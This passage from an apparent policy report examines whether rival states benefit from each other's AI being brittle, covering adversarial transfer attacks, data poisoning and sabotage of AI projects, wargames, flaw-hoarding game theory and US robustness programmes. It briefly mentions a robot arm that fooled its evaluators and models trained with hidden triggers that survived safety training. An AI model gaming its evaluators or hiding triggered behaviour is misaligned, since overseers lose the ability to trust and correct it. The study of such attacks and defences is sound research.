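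But China would still want to be able to keep the weapon locked during its own attack. Patell and Guest point out that each side has an incentive to argue for unlocking conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. This secret knowledge could spoil negotiations over the device meant to build trust. Whether it is easier to hide an attack or invent one depends on the sensor. Jamming a signal may take less skill than forging an authenticated message, but with radar or seismic sensors, inventing an attack may be easier than completely hiding one.

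Patell and Guest suggest a simpler lock, a missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. This would avoid part of the difficulty because the missile would have to determine only its location, not who started a war. States already fit nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use, though these restrain individuals and not the government that owns the weapons. The rival would also need to be satisfied that nobody had tampered with a shield, that it made up a large enough part of the arsenal and that no unlocked replacements existed. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything so intrusive today, and they regard robustness as an unsolved technical problem. Active shields are a reason to do robustness research, but no government can yet cite one as a benefit of having shared that research.

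### Surprise on the battlefield

The first argument for wanting a rival's AI to fail is that its failure would help in combat. If American forces know a pattern that makes Chinese targeting software overlook a ship, fewer of their ships will be hit, but this advantage may not last. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, observes that an attack on a machine-learning defence may have to fit that defence's exact configuration. If the defence changes, the attack may stop working. In a crisis, a state holding such an attack might be tempted to use it while it still works.

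Hoffman is writing about computer networks, where an attacker can test a defence repeatedly. He quotes Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, who calculated that if a detector catches 99 percent of attempts, an attacker who tries 500 times has more than a 99 percent chance of getting through at least once. A painted ship may get only one try, which would give it a 1 percent chance against an equally good detector. In peacetime, forces have few opportunities to test their tricks on the other side's weapons, and the defender has equally few opportunities to discover the flaw. Any advantage would therefore come mostly in the opening days of a war, before the side being fooled had retrained its systems.

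This makes it riskier to rely on a rival's AI failing in battle. A weakness that is useful mainly when exploited by surprise gives an advantage to the side that starts the fighting, and each government has to consider that the other may also have found one to exploit.

### Deterrence that needs a vulnerable rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see a more peaceful use for brittleness. They fear that a state might build AI far beyond human ability and use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before either happens, and the prospect of sabotage should deter states from seeking dominance in the first place. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

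The threat of sabotage works only while sabotage remains possible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. They favour similar understandings not to fortify the largest data centres. In their account, states escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The covert methods include poisoning training data and corrupting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The victim might not notice, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference.

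On this view, a method that protects training data from poisoning could be dangerous in a rival's hands, especially if it works well. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their options for cyberattack so that they need not resort to missiles. If a rival could block covert attacks, only violent options would remain.

Yet most robustness research has little to do with the vulnerability they want to preserve. Their targets are projects to build superhuman AI, and a classifier on a patrol drone poses no risk of world domination. Teaching that classifier to recognise painted vehicles would not protect a data centre's cooling system or the power station that supplies it. The narrow overlap consists mainly of defences against poisoned data and tampered models.

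States can also maintain the threat of sabotage in other ways. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats sabotage as one of several possible futures for AI, argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to disrupt them. States can increase both, so better defences against one method of sabotage need not end deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI developers to improve their security against terrorists and small hostile states. The same measures will also hinder Chinese or American saboteurs, so their programme already accepts that AI projects will become somewhat harder to sabotage.

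A more basic weakness is that the theory rests on an analogy. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, as a model for covert sabotage. Stuxnet shows that such an operation is possible, but not that the fear of one would make a great power hold back.

### Would a state use robust AI more boldly?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe risk compensation as a response to safer technology, and it could take forms other than flying more drones. Chinese commanders who trusted their drones to resist deception might send them closer to American ships or let them fire without human approval. The United States might therefore prefer that China keep doubting its drones.

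Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) provide a limited test in *Human vs. Machine*, which reports a wargame. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group, which had a new AI system that could choose targets and fire automatically. Some teams learned that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, while others were given a figure of 95 to 99 percent. The teams then advised the president on whether to let the AI fire by itself, let it choose targets for a person to approve, or leave both decisions to people.

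Neither the difference in accuracy nor the amount of crew training had a statistically detectable effect on the teams' choices. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that better AI automatically leads to bolder use. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed a moderate effect. It also varied the reliability of the players' own system, not its robustness, and commanders may react differently to the two.

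In the second half of the game, the AI fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese crew members, regardless of what the team had recommended. The players' response depended on whether China was trying to calm the situation or seize control of the waters around Taiwan. So the spillover harm from a military AI failure depends partly on the other government's aims at the time, which better software cannot change.

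Taken with the game by Schneider and colleagues, the result suggests that overconfidence may come more from having an exploit against a rival than from having a more accurate weapon. Players with an exploit took more risks and players with a more accurate weapon did not, but the two games differ too much for a firm comparison. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI affects decisions in a nuclear crisis. A useful one would tell some teams that their rival could deceive their AI and others that it could not.

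### Why a defender might break into its rival's networks

Hoffman's study is the fullest account of how machine learning's weaknesses could themselves cause conflict. He focuses on software that defends computer networks, for example by deciding whether a file is malicious, and argues that its weaknesses could lead to a crisis between two governments even if neither wanted one.

It starts from the premise that engineers who retrain a machine-learning model to remove one weakness may open another. Hoffman cites Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 published defences that had seemed to withstand attackers who adapt. He also cites researchers at the company Skylight Cyber, who found strings of text that made Cylance's antivirus program trust harmful files. When they added such text to 384 malicious files, the program classified 84 percent of them as harmless. Cylance denied that the trick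 was universal and announced a fix soon afterwards. But if every fix leaves other openings, some attack will always work.

An American agency worried about China cannot prepare its software for every attack, so it would want to train it against the ones China is most likely to use. Old examples lose value as Chinese hackers change their methods, and the quickest way to learn which attacks are likely is to break into Chinese networks. If the agency finds a piece of malware there, it can distribute a signature that lets many systems recognise the file without retraining. US Cyber Command already does part of this by publishing information about adversaries' tools to help private companies protect themselves.

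China might discover that the Americans have broken into its networks. They may have done so only to improve their own defences, but the same access would help them prepare an attack. If they have seen a Chinese defensive model, they may have learned how to defeat it, and China has no quick way to find out whether they have. It may respond by breaking into American networks, which the United States would find just as threatening. In a crisis, either side might mistake an old intrusion for the start of an attack and decide to act before the attack goes further.

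Political scientists call this kind of spiral a security dilemma. One state's effort to protect itself makes another less safe, and the second state's response leaves the first worse off than before. This can happen even if both would be content to leave things as they are. Robert Jervis, who set out the idea in a 1978 article, thought the risk depended partly on whether states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is difficult to make when a state spies on a rival's network to defend itself, because the spying can be identical to preparation for an attack.

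The technical step is still well supported, since Vassilev and colleagues considered building models that are both robust and accurate an open problem in 2025. The claim that defenders would turn to intrusion is plausible, but Hoffman infers it from incentives and does not show that any government has broken into a network for this reason. The final step has the weakest support. States have hacked each other for decades, and Hoffman acknowledges that these operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. Schneider and colleagues describe a growing body of case studies, experiments and wargames that finds little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. Hoffman presents his account as a possible worst case, and it assumes that automated cyber defences will become good enough for great powers to depend on.

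If Hoffman is right, the United States may have a reason to want Chinese cyber defences to be robust. China would have one less reason to break into American networks, because it would not need advance warning of unfamiliar attacks if its software could resist them. However, Hoffman notes that robust defences would also give attackers a stronger reason to get in early. An American agency that could no longer defeat a finished Chinese defence might try to sabotage it during development. Some spying would stop and some would move to an earlier stage, and Hoffman does not estimate which change would be larger.

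Sabotage of this sort could also backfire. Hoffman warns that a state that weakens the systems protecting an adversary's critical infrastructure may create an opening for a third party, whose attack could start a crisis. As with a warning system, anyone who finds the weakness could exploit it.

Hoffman's study recommends that states talk to their adversaries about their intentions and explore mutual restraint in the most destabilising attacks on machine learning. Neither step requires them to exchange defensive methods. *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (Hoffman, 2021), a slide presentation from later that year, went further and listed "collaborate on adversarial robustness" among its recommendations for cooperation. The slide does not name the partners, so it cannot be taken as a proposal for the United States to share such work with China.

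### Preferences by type of system

The strength of these arguments depends heavily on the system. A failure in a rival's nuclear warning system could do the most harm, and only a state that wanted to be able to destroy the rival's nuclear forces would gain if the system missed an attack. Conventional targeting software is dangerous to both sides in a crisis but becomes a military target once war begins.

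Robustness in logistics AI comes closest to being a purely competitive good. If an enemy tampers with a supply program, as in Lohn's example, the program's owner runs short of fuel, but nobody receives a false report of an attack. The arguments are most divided over cyber defence, because the same kind of software may guard a payroll office, a laboratory training advanced AI or a nuclear command network.

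The table labels each entry "robust" or "brittle" according to which the argument gives a state reason to want its rival's system to be. The entries are inferences from the arguments. Counting them would be misleading because one nuclear false alarm could outweigh every gain in the logistics column.

| Argument | Nuclear warning | Conventional targeting | Logistics | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
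| A third party could start a war | Robust, above all against false alarms | Robust in peacetime and crises | Little bearing | Robust |
| Fear of a flaw leads to early strikes or delegation | Robust | Robust, less strongly | Little bearing | Robust where it protects military command |
| Active shields could reassure | Robust against false alarms | Robust if the weapon stays locked until an attack | Little bearing | Little bearing |
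| Brittleness gives an advantage in battle | Brittle, for a state planning to destroy nuclear forces | Brittle | Brittle | Brittle |
| The threat of sabotage deters | Little bearing | Little bearing | Little bearing | Brittle where it protects advanced AI projects |
| Robust AI invites bolder use | Brittle | Brittle | Brittle, less strongly | Brittle |
| Defenders spy to learn of attacks | Points both ways | Points both ways, less strongly | Little bearing | Points both ways |

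## Experiments on whether robustness can be kept to one side

A state gains from keeping what it knows about robustness secret only if its rival cannot learn the same thing elsewhere. If the secret is a flaw in the rival's AI, the state's own AI must also be free of that flaw. Machine-learning researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly on civilian image classifiers and chatbots.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

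In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues described changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that mislead a classifier. Two years later Papernot and colleagues wrote about transfer, in which a picture altered to fool one model can also fool another, even if the two have different designs or learned from different data. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes how attackers use this. An attacker who cannot see inside a model builds or downloads a stand-in, develops an attack on it, and then tries that attack on the real target.

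Some doubted that this was a practical danger. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular altered picture would fool an unseen model. A navy that can paint a ship only once would care more about this unpredictability than about the average success rate across thousands of pictures.

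The average depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, altered 500 photographs to fool ResNet-50, a common classifier, and then showed them to three classifiers with other designs. Each colour value in a digital photograph runs from 0 to 255, and the usual test lets an attacker change each value by up to 16. At that limit, the best of seven attack methods fooled the other classifiers 71.9 percent of the time. When the researchers lowered the limit to 4, the best method succeeded only 14.3 percent of the time. All seven still fooled ResNet-50 at least 94 percent of the time, so the lower limit mainly reduced how often the attacks carried over to other classifiers.

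Transfer was rarer still when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Even with changes of up to 16, the best method achieved this 11.7 percent of the time, and most methods less than 1 percent. These figures support Lohn's point that an attacker without a copy of the target has much less control over which error results. Building the attack on a model with the same design as the target did not help much either. Attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded no more than 2.2 percent of the time against a ResNet-50 trained to resist attack.

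Wang and colleagues prefer the stricter limit because a large change may simply degrade the image, without exploiting any weakness the models share. But the looser limit may be closer to the military case, because a navy would not mind degrading the image and a painted hull need not look unpainted. Still, paint has to work from many angles and in changing light, which this test on digital files did not require.

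Researchers have also tested transfer against multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of them rely on an image encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model, and several good encoders are public. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used public encoders to develop attacks, then tried them on commercial models whose workings they could not see. They altered pictures to make the models describe a different, chosen picture. They report more success than earlier transfer attacks had, and show examples that fooled commercial models while still looking like the original pictures.

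This test gives the attacker two advantages over the one with a chosen wrong label. Jia and colleagues worked on several encoders at once, while Wang and colleagues allowed only one stand-in. A free description also only has to resemble the target in meaning, which gives the attacker more room than a fixed list of labels. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is less effective against closed commercial models, because they differ more from the attacker's stand-in.

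An attack developed on a Chinese model can also work on American ones. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to make pictures that provoke needlessly long answers. In a test with 50 pictures, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 22.7 and 30.6 percent more words than they did under an earlier attack of the same kind. The attack wastes computing time but does not make a model misread a scene.

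Attacks can also transfer between language models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, attributes this to biases the models share, which an attacker can exploit by substituting synonyms. Traces left by machine translation can also carry an attack between models trained on different languages. That could matter if one army's software processes reports in English and the other's processes reports in Chinese.

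### What an attacker loses by not knowing the target

Results from Wang and colleagues show that secrecy about a model protects it. In the table, "full knowledge" is an attack's success rate on the model it was built for, and "no knowledge" is its average success rate on other models. "Hardened" classifiers were trained on examples of attacks, and their full-knowledge figure is the mean for four models.

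| Test | Full knowledge | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers, best transfer method, changes up to 16 | 99.8% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary classifiers, best transfer method, changes up to 4 | 96.4% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary classifiers, one chosen wrong label, changes up to 16 | 100% | 11.7% |
| Hardened classifiers, simple attack, changes up to 4 | 30.2% | 5.8% |

Secrecy helps least in the first row, where the attacker may make large changes and any error counts as success. The last row shows the advantage of hardening, which still works after the enemy has captured the model. The same simple attack fooled a fully exposed ordinary classifier every time.

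Real attackers usually know something about their target. *ADVEDM* (2025) tested two attacks on models that help robots and other machines decide what to do. The attacks' success fell by about 20 and 30 percent when the researchers had no knowledge of the target rather than partial knowledge. The attacks still had some effect on commercial models, including GPT-4o.

Arakelyan and colleagues examined which knowledge about a target model helps attackers most. Developers often build a model for their own task by adapting a public base model, which another group has already trained on a huge collection of images. The researchers made 352 models from 21 such bases and compared about 20,000 pairs of targets and stand-ins. Attackers lost most by not knowing whether the developer had retrained the whole base or only added new final layers. Not knowing the developer's training data came second, and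 not knowing the number of added layers mattered least.

An attacker who knows the base model can avoid much of this guesswork. In a test with one widely used base model, an attack built directly on it worked at least as well, on average, as an attack by someone who knew every training choice but not the finished model's weights. It also beat a method that could query the target ten times per picture. Ten queries is few by the standards of researchers, who often allow such methods thousands, but it is generous for an army facing an enemy drone. Retraining the whole base model greatly weakened attacks through stand-ins, but the attack built on the base model remained effective.

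The identity of the base model is therefore one of the most valuable facts to hide, and it may be hard to hide for long. Lohn points out that an enemy could break into the company that designs a drone to learn about its model. Attackers can also reconstruct some models by recording a few hundred or thousand inputs and outputs. This is easier with an online service than with a drone, because people on the ground can't see the labels the drone's model produces.

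Concealment can add to the protection of a robust model, but it has a poor record as a substitute for robustness. Awad and colleagues describe early defences that hid a model's gradients, which attackers use to find the small input changes that do the most damage. Attackers soon adapted and got around these defences.

### When a defence becomes public

The best-known way to harden a classifier is already public, and anyone with enough computing power can use it. Wang and colleagues took four hardened classifiers from a public collection. Awad and colleagues used a published procedure to train hardened versions of 36 model designs. American government programmes have also released defensive tools, so neither the United States nor China can expect to keep such methods to itself.

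Attackers can also practise on published defences. Wang and colleagues studied purifiers, programs that try to clean a picture before the classifier sees it. They built attacks using one public purifier and tested them on eight others, which ranged from simple blurring to AI systems that redraw the picture. The attacks succeeded 80.4 percent of the time on average, with changes of no more than 4. If an army relied on a secret purifier of this kind, an enemy might defeat the purifier by studying a public one.

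However, the attacker's job was easier in the experiment than it would be in war, where an enemy would also have to find out or guess the classifier. To isolate the effect of the purifiers, Wang and colleagues used the same classifier behind all of them and let the attacker know which one it was.

Awad and colleagues found a similar weakness in hardened classifiers. They tested 16 targets on 2,000 pictures altered to fool eight smaller stand-ins, with changes of up to 16. The hardened targets labelled 48.09 percent of the pictures correctly when the attacks were built on ordinary stand-ins. When the attacks were built on hardened stand-ins, they labelled only 13.16 percent correctly, compared with 26.58 percent for ordinary targets. Taken literally, this means that hardening a model makes it more vulnerable to an attacker who uses a hardened stand-in.

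There are two reasons to doubt such a strong conclusion. The accuracy figures include mistakes the hardened models would have made on unaltered pictures. One team also trained all the hardened models by the same procedure, which may have made them more alike than an American and a Chinese model would be. Wang and colleagues discarded pictures that any of their models misclassified before alteration and allowed smaller changes, and found that attacks carried over between hardened classifiers only 5.8 percent of the time. But they agree that hardened models make good stand-ins. With changes of up to 16, a simple attack built on a hardened model fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for an attack built on an ordinary model.

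These experiments suggest that a rival gains only a limited advantage from a published defence, though none measures whether the rival or the publisher gains more. If China copies an American method, American researchers can practise attacking their own version and may learn how to attack the Chinese one. If China does not copy it, Chinese researchers can still practise attacking it, but China's own systems become no harder to fool.

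A paper on hardening classifiers does not reveal details of a particular weapon, such as which photographs a drone learned from, how its sensor processes light or how confident it must be before it raises an alarm. Arakelyan and colleagues' results suggest that the training data, at least, would help an attacker. Lohn notes that a defence may stop attackers who limit the average change to each pixel but not those who limit the largest change. An enemy who knew which defence a drone used would therefore know which attacks were more likely to work. A state can publish its general methods and keep these details secret, much as a cipher can be published if its key stays secret.

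How far these results apply to weapons is uncertain, because few public tests use military systems. Most of these experiments used everyday photographs, and the attackers edited digital files, whereas a military system might combine cameras with radar or infrared sensors. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks through stand-ins were less effective on specialised collections of pets and flowers. Transfer might also be weaker on military images, but that is a guess. Lohn warns that defences that look promising on small images of handwritten digits may fail on detailed pictures of cars and animals.

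*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and AI specialists, adds that much research assumes attackers can alter individual pixels, which may be unrealistic. In one of the better-known demonstrations on a product in use, the Chinese technology company Tencent showed in 2019 that it could make a Tesla veer while driving itself. But a Tesla is a civilian product that anyone can buy to experiment on, unlike an enemy's drone.

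### Hoarding or disclosing a software flaw

Cyber agencies have long had to choose between fixing a flaw and saving it for an attack. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this choice as a game between two states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can keep it secret or tell the software's maker, who immediately fixes it for everyone. The state does not know whether its rival has already found the same flaw.

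After disclosure, both states score 0. If only one state knows of the flaw, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. While the flaw remains, each state also loses δ (delta), the harm done by criminals and others who exploit it.

Suppose the two states are equally skilled and each has an even chance of finding a flaw that the other has found. If δ is 0.2, each expects −0.2 when both hoard and 0 when both disclose. If only one discloses, the discloser expects −0.3 and the hoarder expects 0.2. Each state therefore does better by hoarding, whatever the other does, although both do better when both disclose than when both hoard. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the exchange of robustness discoveries.

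Once δ exceeds one third, one state will disclose even though the other hoards, because leaving the flaw open would do it too much harm. Mutual disclosure is stable only if δ is 1. When the states differ in skill, the weaker one is more likely to disclose. Moore and colleagues also tried a version in which states race to use the flaw. In that version, a state that is quicker to attack than its rival always hoards, however poor its technical skills.

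Whether states hoard a flaw depends heavily on r, the chance that the other side will find the same one. The formulas imply that two equally skilled states both hoard as long as δ is below (1 − r) / (1 + r). This limit is 0.82 when r is 0.1, 0.33 when r is 0.5 and 0.05 when r is 0.9. It falls because keeping a flaw secret justifies less exposure to criminals when the rival will probably find it anyway.

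For ordinary software, r seems to be low. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Ozment, who found that about 8 percent of Microsoft flaws from 2002 to 2004 had more than one discoverer before they became public. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model by the security specialist Katie Moussouris in which attackers and defenders find the same flaws 9 percent of the time in young software and 0.8 percent in mature products. With r this low, the game predicts considerable hoarding.

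It also predicts restraint where both sides are likely to find the same flaws. Moore and colleagues thought this was true of industrial control systems, and noted that few, if any, attacks on them had come to light. Stuxnet, an attack of this kind, became public the same year, so a high chance of rediscovery evidently does not guarantee restraint.

The US government decides whether to disclose software flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying and military operations against the harm it could do to users. According to *Game Theory*, a blog post by the security company ForAllSecure, the National Security Agency has said that it discloses 91 percent of the flaws it discovers. That figure does not show how valuable the other 9 percent are, or how long the agency used the disclosed flaws before disclosing them. The agency has also said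 that attacks using already disclosed flaws are effective, because many owners are slow to install the fix. An attacker may therefore lose less by disclosing a flaw than the game assumes.

### Flaws that both sides have

In the game, both states are assumed to run the same software, which is unlikely for an American and a Chinese drone. But their systems could still share flaws if both were built from the same open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Arakelyan and colleagues show that models can inherit weaknesses from a public base model. Shared flaws could also come from programming tools. Musser and colleagues report that the default image-processing functions in most machine-learning libraries are open to attack.

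If an American agency finds a flaw in a Chinese drone and the flaw comes from a shared base model, American drones built on that model may have it too. Chinese researchers can also look for the flaw by downloading the model and testing it, without access to an American weapon. A shared flaw is therefore more dangerous to the state that hoards it, and harder to keep secret, than a flaw found only in the rival's systems.

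Nobody has established how often a second team rediscovers the same flaw in a trained model. Lohn describes a seemingly infinite supply of imperfections in even the best models, so two teams might never find the same deceptive pattern. But an attacker can use any pattern that works, so the United States gains little protection from keeping one secret if China can find its own way to exploit the base model.

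The harm from leaving a flaw open also varies. Criminals have little use for a flaw that affects only a missile's seeker, so δ may be close to zero, and the game then predicts hoarding for any r below 1. A flaw in a base model that is also used to guide cars or read medical scans could do much more harm, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

Hoarding would still be attractive if a state could secretly repair its own systems and leave its rival's exposed. Moore and colleagues rule this out because the software's maker normally issues the fix to everyone. A military that trains its own models could retrain them secretly, but the repair might be difficult. Programmers can often fix ordinary software by replacing a faulty piece of code, but Musser and colleagues explain that a flaw in a trained model usually comes from how its training data and procedure interact. Removing it may require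 costly retraining, and sometimes there may be no workable fix. They expect some developers to keep using systems with known flaws. A state that hoards a shared flaw may therefore have to leave its own systems exposed to it.

The same difficulty weakens the case for disclosure. In the game, disclosure removes the flaw, but if there is no fix, it may only give the rival a new attack. The case for disclosing a common flaw is strongest when a remedy exists, such as a safer default in a library or a second sensor that checks the first. Secret attacks can also stop working without warning. Musser and colleagues note that when developers keep retraining a model or adapt it separately for many devices, an attack or a fix may not work on every version.

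Organisations can disclose flaws to each other without publishing them. The specialists at the workshop wanted organisations to share information about attacks on AI, but several from industry and government said that no networks existed for this. The specialists disagreed about how open developers should be, and many opposed telling the public about every flaw. Musser and colleagues suggest arrangements ranging from regular informal meetings to a formal organisation. Their proposals concern companies and agencies, not rival militaries.

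A government could also report a flaw in a public base model to the group that released it. Both militaries could then benefit from a repair without revealing anything about their own drones. But repairing the base model would not fix weapons already built on the old version. Each military would have to retrain its own systems, and the slower one would meanwhile be exposed to a flaw its rival knew about.

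## What the two militaries say, fund, publish and classify

If each side gains when the other's AI is brittle, each military should want to protect its own AI, look for ways to defeat its rival's, and keep what it learns secret. American officials' statements and programmes fit the first two expectations fairly well. The American record on secrecy is mixed, because the United States releases general methods for hardening AI but restricts what it learns about particular weapons. There is much less public evidence about China.

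### What officials want

American officials speak more freely about protecting AI than about attacking it. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who manages the SABER programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), said in a DARPA article that soldiers deserve to know that their AI is "secure and resilient to adversarial threats".

DARPA's SABER programme pays outside specialists to attack American military drones and ground vehicles to find out how much damage an enemy could do. The tools built for these tests could evidently also be used against other countries' AI. When a prospective bidder asked whether the work could include ways of attacking "adversarial AI Enabled UAS", meaning drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope" (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025).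 The phrase most naturally refers to enemy drones, although the specialists will attack American ones in the exercises. DARPA also named US Cyber Command, which both attacks and defends networks, among the organisations expected to take up the results.

Other statements are weaker evidence than they first appear. CDO Magazine's *AI vs AI a Very Likely Scenario in Future Warfare* (2024) reports a speech by Jude Sunderbruch, head of the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, who thought future wars would probably involve using one AI to counter another. But his remark that adversaries try to get past "our boundaries" every day concerns defence. In National Defense Magazine, a journalist rather than an official predicted an "interminable battle" in which each side protects its own AI while learning to attack the enemy's. The former CIA official wrote in The Cipher Brief that "defense alone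 is not enough", but the only offensive capability the article describes is a team that attacks its own side's systems to test them.

None of these people says that the United States would be worse off if Chinese AI became more robust. That conclusion follows if American forces plan to deceive Chinese AI, and DARPA's answer to the bidder suggests that they want to be able to.

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that Beijing regards AI as central to modern conflict and as a chance to disrupt American military superiority, and that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been looking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. An army that relies on AI in this way and expects to face American AI has obvious reasons to protect its own systems and to learn how to deceive American ones. But these are inferences from China's position, and they are weaker evidence of what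 the PLA wants than an official's direct answer would be.

### Trust as the next limit on military AI

*Off Target* also gives a reason to expect robustness to matter more as AI improves. It argues that armed forces have so far made limited use of advanced AI mainly because it was not capable enough. CNAS expects that as models improve, "the binding constraint will become trust", and the advantage will go to the country that can field systems it can rely on.

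If CNAS is right, the brittleness of a rival's AI can be useful even when nobody exploits it. For example, a Chinese commander who suspects that a targeting model contains a hidden trigger may leave it switched off, which helps the United States. But the wargame on nuclear command systems showed that people who fear a flaw in their own systems may also respond in more dangerous ways.

Most of the working paper concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. In one of its examples, a robotic arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. No enemy was involved in that case, but CNAS sees a large overlap between misalignment and sabotage, since a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one and many of the same tools help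 against both. It cites an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to behave harmfully only when a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training.

This overlap makes robustness harder to separate from accident avoidance. If American researchers found a reliable way to detect hidden behaviour in a model and shared it with China to prevent accidents, Chinese engineers could use the same method to find a trigger that an American agency had planted.

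The claim about trust is a forecast, and Pentagon policy gives some reason to doubt it. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in *Off Target*, the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Leaders who act on that principle will field some systems before they fully trust them. Trust would then have more effect on how well the systems work in a war than on whether leaders deploy them. If both countries took this approach, each could exploit more weaknesses in the other's AI but would also face a greater risk of accidents from it.

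CNAS recommends work on cryptographic methods that would let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets. One benefit it lists is that the United States could use these methods to give other countries credible assurances about how it develops AI. It does not conclude that the United States should keep everything about trustworthy AI to itself.

### Open programmes on general methods

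DARPA's first large programme on deceptive inputs was open. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), sought theory, general defences and realistic tests, and excluded proposals that dealt only with specific attacks. Researchers had to deliver publications and source code. They could use only attacks that others had already published, and inventing new ones was out of scope.

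DARPA also doubted that hiding a model would protect it. It wanted GARD to cover attackers who know almost nothing about their target, partly because such attacks defeat any defence that relies only on hiding the model. The later transfer experiments suggest that DARPA was too pessimistic, at least about attackers who can make only small changes.

In December 2021, DARPA announced the public release of software and data from its GARD programme (DARPA, 2021). The resources included Armory, a platform for testing defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox; APRICOT, a dataset of adversarial patches; and training materials, with contributors including IBM, Google Research and the University of Chicago. MeriTalk reported that Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at the time, compared the approach to cryptography, in which researchers improve their methods by inviting others to attack them.

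The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office began taking over GARD's results in 2024. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the open-source tools were meant to "raise defenses broadly", and that the office could customise them for military use. He did not offer to release the customised versions. The Pentagon had requested a modest $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, but its spending on classified work cannot be inferred from that figure.

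American intelligence agencies were just as open about their research on hidden triggers. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), their equivalent of DARPA, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its original aim as detecting whether someone had tampered with a model, especially one that mattered to American intelligence. An extension in 2022 added more types of AI and research on removing the triggers.

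The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the programme's datasets and ran a public leaderboard for detection methods. Researchers outside the programme could enter their own methods, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. NIST also released leftover models in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* collection, with a warning that some might be poorly trained. Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, a contractor's account, credits TrojAI with more than 150 academic publications and reports that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain used the programme's data to develop defences.

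IARPA also published unfavourable findings. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a trigger from a model and be sure that the model is clean. Detection methods that work on images often fail on text, and the researchers call large language models "a security crisis". They also found that models can develop triggers that nobody planted. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Some of the programme's methods can help find such shortcuts, which also cause errors when no attacker is present. In the extended model, these methods have a substantial c because they reduce accidents as well as strengthening a military against its enemies.

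The openness of GARD and TrojAI counts against the idea that states keep all knowledge of robustness secret, but it doesn't show that Washington wants Chinese AI to be robust. Reese and colleagues say IARPA chose openness to draw on talent around the world, although fewer outsiders took part than it had hoped. The algebraic model left out the benefit of outside help because it assumed that sharing a discovery only helps the rival. A government may publish its methods because it expects outsiders to find mistakes in them, even if it would prefer that China never used those methods.

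### Closed work on military systems

Published research rarely tests attacks on AI under battlefield conditions, so DARPA considers the security risks of AI in battlefield systems "largely unknown". SABER, the programme that Bastian manages, is supposed to measure those risks in two series of field exercises, the first with ground vehicles and the second with small helicopter-like drones.

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets very different terms from GARD's.

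| | GARD, 2019 | SABER, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 48 months | 24 months |
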